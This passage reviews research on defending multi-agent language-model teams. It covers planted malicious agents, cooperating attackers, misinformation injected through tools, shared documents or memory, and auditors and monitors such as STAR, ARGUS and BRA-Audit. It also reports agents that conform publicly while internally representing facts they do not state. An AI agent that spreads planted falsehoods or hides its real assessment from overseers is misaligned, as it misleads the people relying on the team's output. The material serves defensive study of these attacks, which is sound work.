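This is reassuring for teams in which every agent answers the same question, but it provides little evidence about correct dissenters. The undefended teams answered every question in the second set correctly, so any agent that disagreed with the majority there would have been wrong.

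Pruning does more harm when each agent has its own job. Xu and colleagues tested teams of five in which one agent picked out names, another retrieved documents, a third selected evidence, a fourth reasoned about it and a fifth wrote the answer. Under attack, the teams produced any final output on only 68% of tasks with G-Safeguard and 66% with BlindGuard.

A false positive can improve a defense's score on the usual measure of attack success. Miao and colleagues describe a team of agents, connected in a star, that was asked where an aristocratic fox hunter might live. BlindGuard wrongly flagged the honest agent at the hub. Removing that agent improved the result because it stopped a malicious agent's wrong answer from reaching the others, but it would also have stopped a right answer from an outer agent.

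### How often the minority is right

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested three agents on 1,754 questions about science, common sense, math and other subjects. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each answered alone and then took part in two rounds of debate. The final vote split two to one on 686 questions (39.1%), and the dissenter was right on 175 of those (25.5%).

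The majority vote was right 74.3% of the time. If the team had sided with the dissenter only in those 175 cases, it would have been right 84.3% of the time. The share of split votes in which the dissenter was right ranged from 14.0% on a test of what pronouns refer to up to 47.0% on one set of common sense questions. A fixed rule about how seriously to take a lone dissenter would therefore work badly for some tasks.

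Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in six systems whose agents act as medical specialists, in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. In one case, the radiologist agent correctly identified enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. Two other agents read the ventricles as normal, and the agent that combined the opinions adopted their reading.

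An automated auditor found that a wrong consensus had suppressed a correct minority in 5.11% of 14,400 cases. The rate was about 4% when agents first combined their opinions and 17% to 19% in the second and third rounds. Part of that rise may come from selection, since cases that need further rounds are more likely to be disputed. The 5.11% is a share of all cases, including those in which nobody disagreed. The comparable figure for He and colleagues' debates is 175 of all 1,754 questions, or 10.0%.

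The auditor also made mistakes. Medical experts reviewed 200 of its positive findings, 20 for each of ten kinds of failure, and upheld 152. They also found six failures among 200 cases it had cleared. The true rate of suppressed minorities could therefore be somewhat lower or higher than 5.11%.

Giving specialists more weight would not reliably solve this. In 28.76% of cases, the auditor found the opposite problem, in which a system accepted an opinion because of the agent's role without checking the evidence. In one of these cases, two specialists gave the same reading of a scan, but the system followed a third agent because it was labeled "Radiology".

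### Dissenters that give in

A correct dissenter can change the result only if it keeps its answer and some of the other agents accept it. Wu, Li and Li (2025) studied this in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* using logic puzzles about who is telling the truth. Agents proposed a full solution, then discussed the puzzle's characters one at a time and could revise their answers after each discussion.

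Wu and colleagues found that agents that began a discussion in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority switched to the right answer in 34.4% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5 mini and 3.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A dissenter with the right answer therefore had little chance of persuading a weak model. Although these switches were rare, they had the strongest positive link with final accuracy of all the changes tracked, and the link was stronger on harder puzzles. Teams also tended to finish with more right answers when they started without a clear majority. The study used only one kind of puzzle, in which an agent can check an argument without finding new facts.

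Some dissenters never state their disagreement. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model the effect with three quantities. An agent that disagrees with the majority it sees states the majority's answer anyway with probability c. If it does, it comes to hold that answer itself with probability a. Gamma (γ) is the net rate at which agents that state their own view move toward the right answer when they see disagreement. A small correct minority grows if

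(1 − c)γ > c × a, or equivalently c < γ / (γ + a).

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the critical value of c is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. When agents hide their disagreement 40% of the time (c = 0.4), correction (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) exceeds conversion to the majority (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20), and the correct minority grows. When they hide it 70% of the time (c = 0.7), correction falls to 0.18 and conversion rises to 0.35, so the minority dies out.

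Mansuri and colleagues tested the model by giving agents private clues that they had to combine and comparing each agent's public answer with its answer to a separate private query. Discussion helped less as withholding rose above the critical value. The pattern appeared on two of three outside benchmarks and was unclear on the third.

A private answer is still a statement by the model. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) examines the models' internal activations instead. In one example, an agent is asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. It first answers "Madrid", and three scripted agents then all say "Rome". If the agent switches to "Rome", Ni and Zou check whether its activations still represent Spain, which nobody has mentioned.

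They used the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations into words the model is ready to produce. The table shows how much more often the original connecting fact, such as Spain, ranked among the top 100 tokens than an unrelated control did. The last two columns come from a separate experiment in which three copies of each model debated freely. These columns compare a vote on what the agents said after one round with a vote on the answers the lens ranked highest in their activations.

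| Model | Agents that gave in | Original fact above control, agents that gave in | Stated votes right | Internal votes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 85 points | 76% | 71% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 22 points | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 24 points | 81% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 3 points | 71% | 69% |

In three of the four models, agents that gave in still clearly represented their original premise. Llama did too, by 25 points, when the researchers hid its earlier answer. The number of agents that agree can therefore overstate how far they have been persuaded.

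Counting the agents' internal views generally didn't improve the vote. The exception was Qwen3.6-27B in later rounds, where the accuracy of stated votes fell to 30% and was then 44%, while the accuracy of votes based on internal views stayed between 66% and 69%. Most of the agents that abandoned a right answer in those rounds moved to answers that no other agent had given, so conformity doesn't explain the drop.

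Ni and Zou also stress that an agent can represent a premise without believing it. It may work out "Spain" whenever it reads the question, whatever it then concludes. The lens can help identify some agents worth questioning again, but not which of them are right.

### Remedies with test results

Minority Sentinel, a classifier tested by He and colleagues, estimates the probability that the dissenter in a debate is right and overturns the majority vote only when that probability exceeds a threshold. It uses 22 features of the debate, including whether the dissenter kept its answer, whether it brought new arguments, how much support each side's reasoning received, and how GPT-4o rated that reasoning.

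| Rule for split votes | Rightly overturned | Wrongly overturned | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the dissenter | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o judges the debate | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |

Minority Sentinel, a classifier trained on labeled debates, overturned 48 votes. This corrected 39 answers and spoiled 9, for a gain of 1.71 points ((39 − 9) / 1,754). The classifier recovered only 22.3% of the correct dissenters. The judge recovered 40.0%, but it overturned 164 votes and made the team worse. He and colleagues attribute this to knowledge gaps that the judge shares with the debaters, but the classifier's greater caution may matter as much. A judge that had to be very confident before overturning a vote might also do better.

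The reported gain is somewhat optimistic because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each set of questions, using the same questions on which they measured the gain. The best single threshold for all six sets gave a gain of 1.08 points. The classifier also faced no malicious agents. In six of its nine mistakes, a wrong dissenter held firm and argued much as correct dissenters do, and an attacker could learn to do the same.

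Telling agents to speak up is a simpler remedy. When Mansuri and colleagues told agents to answer honestly, the agents withheld less and gained more from discussion than when told to value cohesion. But stating a view doesn't make others consider it. Models that reasoned at length before answering withheld less than GPT-4o-mini, yet they were more likely to adopt the majority's answer privately as well, and they mostly shared evidence for their own answer. They gained more from discussion with reasoning switched off.

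Showing an agent its own earlier answer can help it keep that answer, but the effect depends on the model. In Ni and Zou's tests, Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't. Llama gave in more often when it could see its earlier answer (90%) than when it couldn't (71%). The reminder would presumably also help an agent keep a wrong answer.

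Xu and colleagues tested correction as an alternative to exclusion. When AcMAS flags an agent, it shifts the agent's activations toward the average from normal runs and has the agent write its response again:

new activations = old activations + λ × (normal average − old activations).

The strength λ rises from 0 at the detection threshold of 0.12 to 1 at a distance of 0.35. An agent at a distance of 0.20 would have a λ of (0.20 − 0.12) / (0.35 − 0.12), or about 0.35.

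In a comparison using the same detector, 98% of tasks produced a final output when AcMAS corrected the flagged agents, and 68% did when it isolated them. The attack success rate, here the share of attacks that achieved their goal, was 5% with correction and 15% with isolation. Correction keeps a team working, but it may not protect a correct dissenter. The search agent would stay in the dam team, but shifting its activations toward normal could remove the disagreement that made it useful. The method also requires access to a model's activations, as does CP-WBFT's hidden-level probe.

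*INFA-Guard* (2026) separates attackers from the agents they have infected, so a system could remove the attackers and correct the infected agents. When an agent that seemed honest suddenly looks more likely to be infected, the method labels that agent's most suspicious neighbor as an attacker or as infected. It might do the same to a correct dissenter that has just persuaded a neighbor.

### Proposals that still need tests

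A system could treat a detector's alarm only as a reason to investigate an agent, and exclude the agent only if it finds evidence. In the base-rate example, suppose a second check confirms 90% of the flagged compromised agents and wrongly confirms 5% of the flagged honest ones, independently of the first check. It would confirm 72 compromised agents and about 50 honest ones, so the share of exclusions that are correct would rise from 7.5% to about 59%. The system would have to investigate 1,070 agents and would let eight more compromised ones through.

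A defense should silence an agent only if the evidence contradicts its claim, since a lack of support may just mean that no other agent could open the document. The second check also shouldn't rely on the same sources as the majority.

He and colleagues describe an earlier system, AgentAuditor, for disputes about an answer. It arranges the agents' reasoning in a tree and examines the evidence only where their disagreement decides the result. In the dam team, that disagreement would be over whether the inspection took place, and the council minutes would count for more than the number of agents on each side.

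Zhu and colleagues propose that medical systems keep minority reports, which would show doctors how the agents voted, why some disagreed and which contradictions remain. They did not test whether the reports improve doctors' decisions. For the dam, the final report could state that one agent had found minutes recording a cancellation, and the town could check the minutes before postponing an inspection. At the rate in He and colleagues' debates, however, about three out of four such reports would be wrong. Readers might start ignoring them, and a malicious agent could use them to keep a false claim in view. Minority reports also can't include disagreement that an agent never stated.

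An appeal would let an excluded agent present its evidence and rejoin the team if the evidence held up. Neither G-Safeguard nor BlindGuard allows one. Some message filters let the sender rewrite a blocked message, but the same filter then checks the new version, and a correct dissenter can pass only by dropping the claim. A useful appeal would need a different checker with access to the source. The losses from GPT-4o's rulings suggest that asking another model to reread the same debate isn't enough.

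## How much accuracy do the defenses recover, and at what cost?

Published gains can't be ranked directly because papers use the same name for different measures. Wang and colleagues measure attack success rate as a share of agents in their tests of G-Safeguard, while Luo and colleagues measure it as a share of questions in their tests of STAR.

| Measure | Tests of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
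| Attack success rate | G-Safeguard | Agents that misbehave or answer wrongly |
| Attack success rate | STAR | Final answers that match the attacker's target |
| Misinformation score | ARGUS | How far the output serves the misleading goal, as rated by a judge model from 0 to 10 |
| Task success rate | STAR | Final answers that match the answer key |
| Task success rate | ARGUS | Outputs that a judge model finds close enough to a reference solution |

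Suppose three honest agents and two malicious ones vote on an answer. If the malicious agents mislead one honest agent, the attacker wins by three votes to two. This is a complete success for the attacker by STAR's measure. G-Safeguard's measure gives 33% if it covers only the honest agents and 60% if it covers all five. In Wang and colleagues' team of 20 agents, the rate starts at 0%, which suggests that they left out the attackers there. A defense that reduced the number of misled agents from three to one would lower G-Safeguard's measure from 100% to 33% or 60%, but it wouldn't change STAR's because the attacker would still win the vote.

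Accuracy doesn't always rise as much as attack success falls. In one of Luo and colleagues' tests, the Challenger and Inspector together cut the attack success rate by 29.75 percentage points but raised task success by only 25.25. In the remaining cases, the agents avoided the attacker's answer but still got the question wrong.

### Fewer false claims and fewer true ones

A defense can also remove true claims along with false ones. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three models answer questions on topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire, with each model reading the earlier answers. They split every answer into claims and scored how poorly the evidence supported each one. In chains of three, the average score improved, falling from 0.422 at the first model to 0.272 at the last, but factual accuracy, which measures agreement with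 reference facts, also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

An editor can lower the share of false claims in a report while also deleting true ones, because the share is calculated only over the claims that remain. If a report contains six true claims and four false ones, 40% of its claims are false. Deleting three false claims and two true ones brings this down to 20%, but the reader loses two facts. Jamshidi and colleagues found that 54.6% of the claims they followed from one model to the next were corrected or weakened, while 15.2% involved deletions or harmful changes to true claims.

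The size of the improvement is uncertain, though. The published average for GPT-5.3 equals the average for all first positions, and Llama 3 70B's equals the average for all third positions, so GPT-5.3 seems to have always gone first and Llama last. Part of the fall may therefore be a difference between the two models. Searching for documents did better on both measures. Compared with a single model, it reduced the score from 0.418 to 0.333 and raised accuracy slightly, from 0.792 to 0.798.

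Whether a defense appears to help can depend on the kind of false claim being measured. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) separates claims that contradict a reference from claims that a model made up. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, replacing a single agent with a panel reduced contradictions from 0.056 to 0.049 but raised fabrications from 0.147 to 0.174.

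### Five defenses on the same questions

Luo and colleagues tested five defenses under the same conditions, so their results can be compared directly. Teams of five agents, two of them malicious, discussed each question for three rounds and then voted. The teams ran on Qwen-Plus, GPT-5-Nano or GPT-3.5-Turbo and answered 400 questions on each of three subjects: general knowledge, common sense and logic.

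The malicious agents worked separately in half of the tests and cooperated in the other half. When cooperating, each one read its ally's latest message, then either endorsed the argument or, if it seemed weak, added a new one for the same wrong answer. Cooperation reduced the average success of undefended teams from 35.67% to 30.33%. The largest drop was with GPT-5-Nano on general knowledge, from 53.50% to 39.25%.

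The table shows task success rates in percent, averaged over the three models. The first three columns also average over both kinds of attack, and the last two columns also average over all the questions.

| Defense | General knowledge | Common sense | Logic | Separate attackers | Cooperating attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 27.9 | 21.1 | 35.7 | 30.3 |
| Challenger and Inspector | 61.1 | 45.6 | 29.6 | 47.7 | 43.3 |
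| ARGUS | 64.5 | 47.2 | 33.8 | 49.3 | 47.7 |
| BlindGuard | 64.4 | 56.0 | 35.7 | 55.9 | 48.2 |
| G-Safeguard | 70.8 | 45.9 | 57.0 | 56.5 | 59.3 |
| STAR | 80.5 | 72.4 | 56.4 | 70.0 | 69.6 |

STAR had the best result in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, question set and attack. Cooperation hardly affected STAR's results but lowered BlindGuard's by almost eight points, probably because agents that repeat each other's arguments stand out less.

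G-Safeguard won the other three combinations, all on logic questions.

| Logic questions | No defense | G-Safeguard | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus, separate attackers | 48.75 | 76.75 | 75.00 |
| GPT-5-Nano, separate attackers | 18.50 | 47.25 | 45.25 |
| GPT-5-Nano, cooperating attackers | 6.50 | 52.00 | 41.00 |

With 400 questions, a difference of two points could easily be chance, but 11 points probably isn't. A weakness on logic would fit STAR's sentence-by-sentence checks, but that weakness may not be stable. When Luo and colleagues ran four rounds with seven agents, three of them malicious, STAR was slightly ahead in the third case as well, by 51.00% to 50.25%.

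Luo and colleagues developed STAR, and one of their settings may have favored it. Every defense could flag up to three agents per round, although only two were malicious, so a third flag would fall on an honest agent. That mistake does more harm when the defense cuts off the agent than when it only adds corrections to the agent's message. They also don't report the same teams' accuracy without attackers, so the results show how much accuracy each defense gained but not what share of the loss it recovered.

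### Correcting messages or cutting off agents

STAR corrects false sentences and excludes suspected agents from the final vote. Luo and colleagues switched off one part at a time. The middle column shows results for Qwen-Plus on general knowledge with separate attackers, and the last column averages all 18 combinations.

| Version | One example (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full STAR | 86.00 | 69.8 |
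| Correction only | 85.25 | 63.8 |
| Exclusion only | 77.00 | 45.0 |
| No defense | 73.75 | 33.0 |

Correction alone achieved most of the gain. Exclusion added less than a point in the example but about six points on average, and it helped the weakest model most. This is a somewhat unfair test of exclusion because STAR excludes suspects only from the vote, after their uncorrected messages have already reached the other agents. G-Safeguard acts earlier by pruning suspects between rounds.

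The paper on ARGUS, *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, compares correction with pruning more directly, on tasks that agents divide among themselves. Pruning with G-Safeguard reduced the average misinformation score with all four models. But task success fell slightly with two of them (from 67.07% to 65.64% with GPT-4o and from 80.72% to 79.59% with DeepSeek-V3) and rose by about one point with the other two. These changes amount to only a few tasks each, so pruning probably made no difference to task success.

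The clearest contrast comes from false claims that entered through a tool. These are averages over the four models.

| Defense | Misinformation score (0 to 10) | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.32 | 75.3% |
| G-Safeguard | 2.84 | 74.6% |
| ARGUS | 2.77 | 84.1% |

The two defenses removed almost the same amount of misinformation, but only ARGUS helped the teams finish their tasks. A likely reason is that pruning also removes the suspected agent's useful work.

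When the false text was in a shared document collection, G-Safeguard had no effect on the average misinformation score (4.95 compared with 4.94 without a defense), because the remaining agents could still retrieve the text.

The published gain of 10.33 points for ARGUS is somewhat too high. In Li and colleagues' detailed results, teams average 70.80% without the defense and 78.03% with it, a gain of about 7.2 points.

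### Tokens for each extra correct answer

Luo and colleagues also counted tokens for the three defenses that use a language model as a checker. A team with no defense used 17,707 tokens per question.

| Defense | Tokens relative to no defense | Extra tokens per question | Gain in task success (points) | Extra tokens per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger and Inspector | 1.40 | 7,012 | 12.5 | 56,000 |
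| STAR | 2.03 | 18,322 | 36.8 | 50,000 |
| ARGUS | 7.66 | 117,922 | 15.5 | 762,000 |

The last column shows the extra tokens divided by the gain. Over 100 questions, STAR uses about 1.83 million extra tokens and produces about 37 more correct answers, or about one per 50,000 extra tokens. By this measure, STAR is slightly more efficient than the Challenger and Inspector, even though it uses more tokens per question.

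The calculation assumes that the average token count applies to all 18 combinations and that every token costs the same, although providers usually charge more for output than for input. It also assumes an attack on every question. If attackers targeted only one question in 100 and STAR neither helped nor harmed the others, each extra correct answer would take about 5 million tokens. STAR also uses more tokens per extra correct answer when the undefended team already does well. With Qwen-Plus on general knowledge and separate attackers, STAR gained only 12.25 points, or about 150,000 tokens per extra correct answer.

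G-Safeguard and BlindGuard don't appear in the token comparison because they check messages with small neural networks instead of a language model. Most of their overhead comes from training. To train G-Safeguard against altered instructions, Wang and colleagues generated conversations from 800 combinations of questions and topologies. If each conversation used as many tokens as Luo and colleagues measured per question without a defense, the total would be about 14 million tokens, which is what STAR adds over roughly 770 questions. After that many questions, G-Safeguard would use fewer additional tokens than STAR, unless a new kind of attack required new training data.

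Delay probably follows a similar pattern. The models in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains took about 10 seconds per response on average, and a full chain of three took about 34 seconds, compared with 5 for its first model alone. A checking agent adds at least one such response to each round, and the next round has to wait for its corrections. A small neural network also makes the next round wait, but should take much less time.

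### Misinformed agents without an attacker

In all these tests, someone planted the falsehood intending it to spread. Becker and colleagues studied teams in which every agent was sincere but some had read a false passage. They tested three open models (Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS 120B) on questions about common sense, general knowledge and moral judgment. A false passage about the question reduced a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Passages that were irrelevant or had no content usually reduced it by at most 6 points, and the style of a false passage made little difference.

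A team with one misinformed agent can look robust simply because the other agents outvote it. To account for this, Becker and colleagues compared each debate with an exposure-matched baseline, in which three copies of the same model answer without communicating and the majority answer wins. The same number of copies read the false passage as in the debate.

Suppose an informed agent is right 80% of the time and a misinformed one 20% of the time. If two informed agents and one misinformed agent vote independently, the majority is right in 0.8² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 70.4% of cases. A debate among them that also reaches 70% has added no accuracy beyond voting, even though it beats the misinformed agent alone by 50 percentage points.

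When one of the three agents was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the baseline, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models when the team decided by vote. The misinformed agent sometimes persuaded agents that would otherwise have outvoted it. Debate also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the baseline.

When two or all three agents had read the false passage, debate with a vote beat the baseline by up to 24 points. GLM and GPT-OSS gained on all three kinds of question, while Llama's gains were less consistent. An independent vote among mostly misinformed agents tends to confirm the error, but in a debate one agent that doubts the passage can persuade the others. Even with debate, a team whose agents had all read the passage scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't.

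The best decision rule also depends on how many agents are misinformed. Becker and colleagues compared a vote with a form of consensus in which the last speaker's answer becomes the group's answer. With one misinformed agent, voting was 6 to 13 points better on moral questions for every model and on common sense questions for GPT-OSS, mainly because the misinformed agent sometimes spoke last. With three misinformed agents, consensus was about equal to voting or up to 9 points better.

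### A single skeptical sentence

The defense that takes the least work in these studies is adding a sentence to the prompt to warn agents that the additional information may be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, Becker and colleagues found that this warning improved accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and question set, by up to 18 points with voting and 28 with consensus. When only one agent was misinformed, the warning helped less often, and the gains were 6 to 10 points, because the other two agents usually outvoted the misinformed one.

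Skepticism could also make agents reject true information. With a true passage or no passage, accuracy under voting changed by −6 to +3 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but a loss of a few points is still possible in some settings. For teams that read web pages or other people's documents, the possible gain seems worth that risk, especially since the sentence adds almost no tokens.

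Asking agents to review information worked less well in tests by Li and colleagues. Prompts that told agents to reconsider what they had read raised average task success by only about 1.4 points, compared with about 7.2 for ARGUS. The falsehoods came from an attacker and, in some tests, were part of an agent's own instructions, which a general warning may not override.

Becker and colleagues probably overestimated both the harm from misleading passages and the benefit of defending against them, because their debates used only passages that two judge models had confirmed as pointing to a wrong answer. On the two question sets where each question had only two possible answers, these passages reduced a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as the other passages did.

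### Newer tests with a baseline

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report results without an attack in *BRA-Audit*, so readers can calculate what share of the loss each defense recovered. They instructed 20% of the agents to make the task fail. The agent teams ran on Qwen3-235B and worked on coordination problems, logic questions and open-ended research proposals.

Their own method, BRA-Audit, chooses which outputs a checking agent should audit. It gives each output a weight:

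weight = rounds since the last audit of its agent × (1 + number of later outputs that depend on it).

The exposure of an output is its own weight plus the weights of all unaudited outputs that it builds on. BRA-Audit picks the audits that most reduce total exposure. Suppose the dam team works as a chain with one search agent, no agent has had a recent audit, and BRA-Audit can choose one output to audit.

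| Output to audit | Weight | Exposure up to this output | Later outputs protected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent's | 4 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Lead agent's | 3 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Writer's | 2 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Reviewer's | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The lead agent's output is the best one to audit, since that audit covers two agents' work and protects two more. In the last round, BRA-Audit always checks the agent that produces the final result. If an audit finds a problem, the system blocks the affected work and has the agents redo it.

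The next table shows the share of the lost score that each defense recovered. The number in parentheses is the team's token use relative to an undefended team without an attack.

| Defense | Coordination | Logic | Research proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent (turns safety rules into checks) | 36% (1.6) | 24% (1.4) | 41% (1.3) |
| AuditAgent (audits each round) | 73% (1.8) | 78% (1.4) | 68% (1.4) |
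| TrinityGuard (fixed monitors) | 86% (2.1) | 89% (1.6) | 83% (1.6) |
| BRA-Audit | 101% (2.0) | 89% (1.5) | 101% (1.7) |
| PeerGuard (agents inspect each other) | 105% (2.5) | 94% (1.9) | 102% (2.1) |
| Debate | 113% (2.9) | 103% (2.6) | 105% (2.6) |

Several defenses recovered more than 100% of the lost accuracy, meaning that the defended team under attack did better than an undefended team that wasn't attacked. Extra checking evidently improves answers in general, so not all of the gain is protection against the attack. Debate did best but used the most tokens. The comparison also lacks an exposure-matched vote, which matched or beat debate in Becker and colleagues' tests when few agents were misinformed.

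The first audits were by far the most valuable. These are the results of BRA-Audit on the logic questions.

| Share of outputs audited | Accuracy under attack | Tokens per question | False alarms without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 6,778 | None |
| 20% | 76.0% | 6,900 | 0% |
| 40% | 86.0% | 8,175 | 4.7% |
| 100% | 89.3% | 11,310 | 12.0% |

Auditing a fifth of the outputs nearly doubled accuracy and took hardly any more tokens than leaving the team undefended, because the attack made the agents write more. Raising the share from 20% to 40% took about 13,000 tokens per extra correct answer, and raising it from 40% to 100% took about 95,000. More audits also caused more false alarms. Choosing the 40% at random lowered accuracy by only four points, or six of the 150 questions, so on logic questions the number of audits mattered more than which outputs were audited. On research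 proposals, the choice of outputs made twice as much difference.

False claims are also easier to detect in early audits. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) found that 72.0% of false claims were detectable in the first agent's output, but only 50.9% after three further transformations.

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests a defense against false claims that agents store in memory and use in later tasks. The defense checks a stored item when an agent writes it, retrieves it, moves it to shared memory or reuses it from another agent. It scores the item's risk using fixed rules about wording and origin, so the scoring uses no language-model tokens. On one benchmark, the defense's success rate was 88.4% with checks at all four points, compared with 65.0% when the same rules applied only at retrieval. However, the defense adjusted each memory's trust level using the benchmark's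 correct answers, which a team wouldn't have in practice.

### From test questions to the agents of late 2026

Most of the models in these comparisons are small or old, and stronger models may gain less from the defenses. In Luo and colleagues' tests, STAR added an average of 50 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 38 for GPT-5-Nano and 23 for Qwen-Plus, which resisted the attacks best without a defense. But the malicious agents in these tests ran on the same model as the honest ones, and future attackers will also use stronger models. Both the size of the gains and the ranking of the defenses could therefore change.

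Multiple-choice questions are also easier to defend than ordinary work. The malicious agent has to argue for one of a few listed answers, every honest agent sees the whole question, and losing one agent does little harm. None of this is true of the dam team. The research proposals and the tasks used to test ARGUS are closer to ordinary work, but judge models scored the results, and a judge could miss the same plausible falsehood the team missed.

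The token ratios may generalize better than the accuracy figures. With four agents, BRA-Audit's teams used 2.3 times as many tokens as unattacked teams, and with eight or 16 agents they used 2.0 times as many. These teams were still much smaller than Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents, and results on short test questions are weak evidence about tasks that last for days, where redoing work after finding an error late could use more tokens than all the audits.
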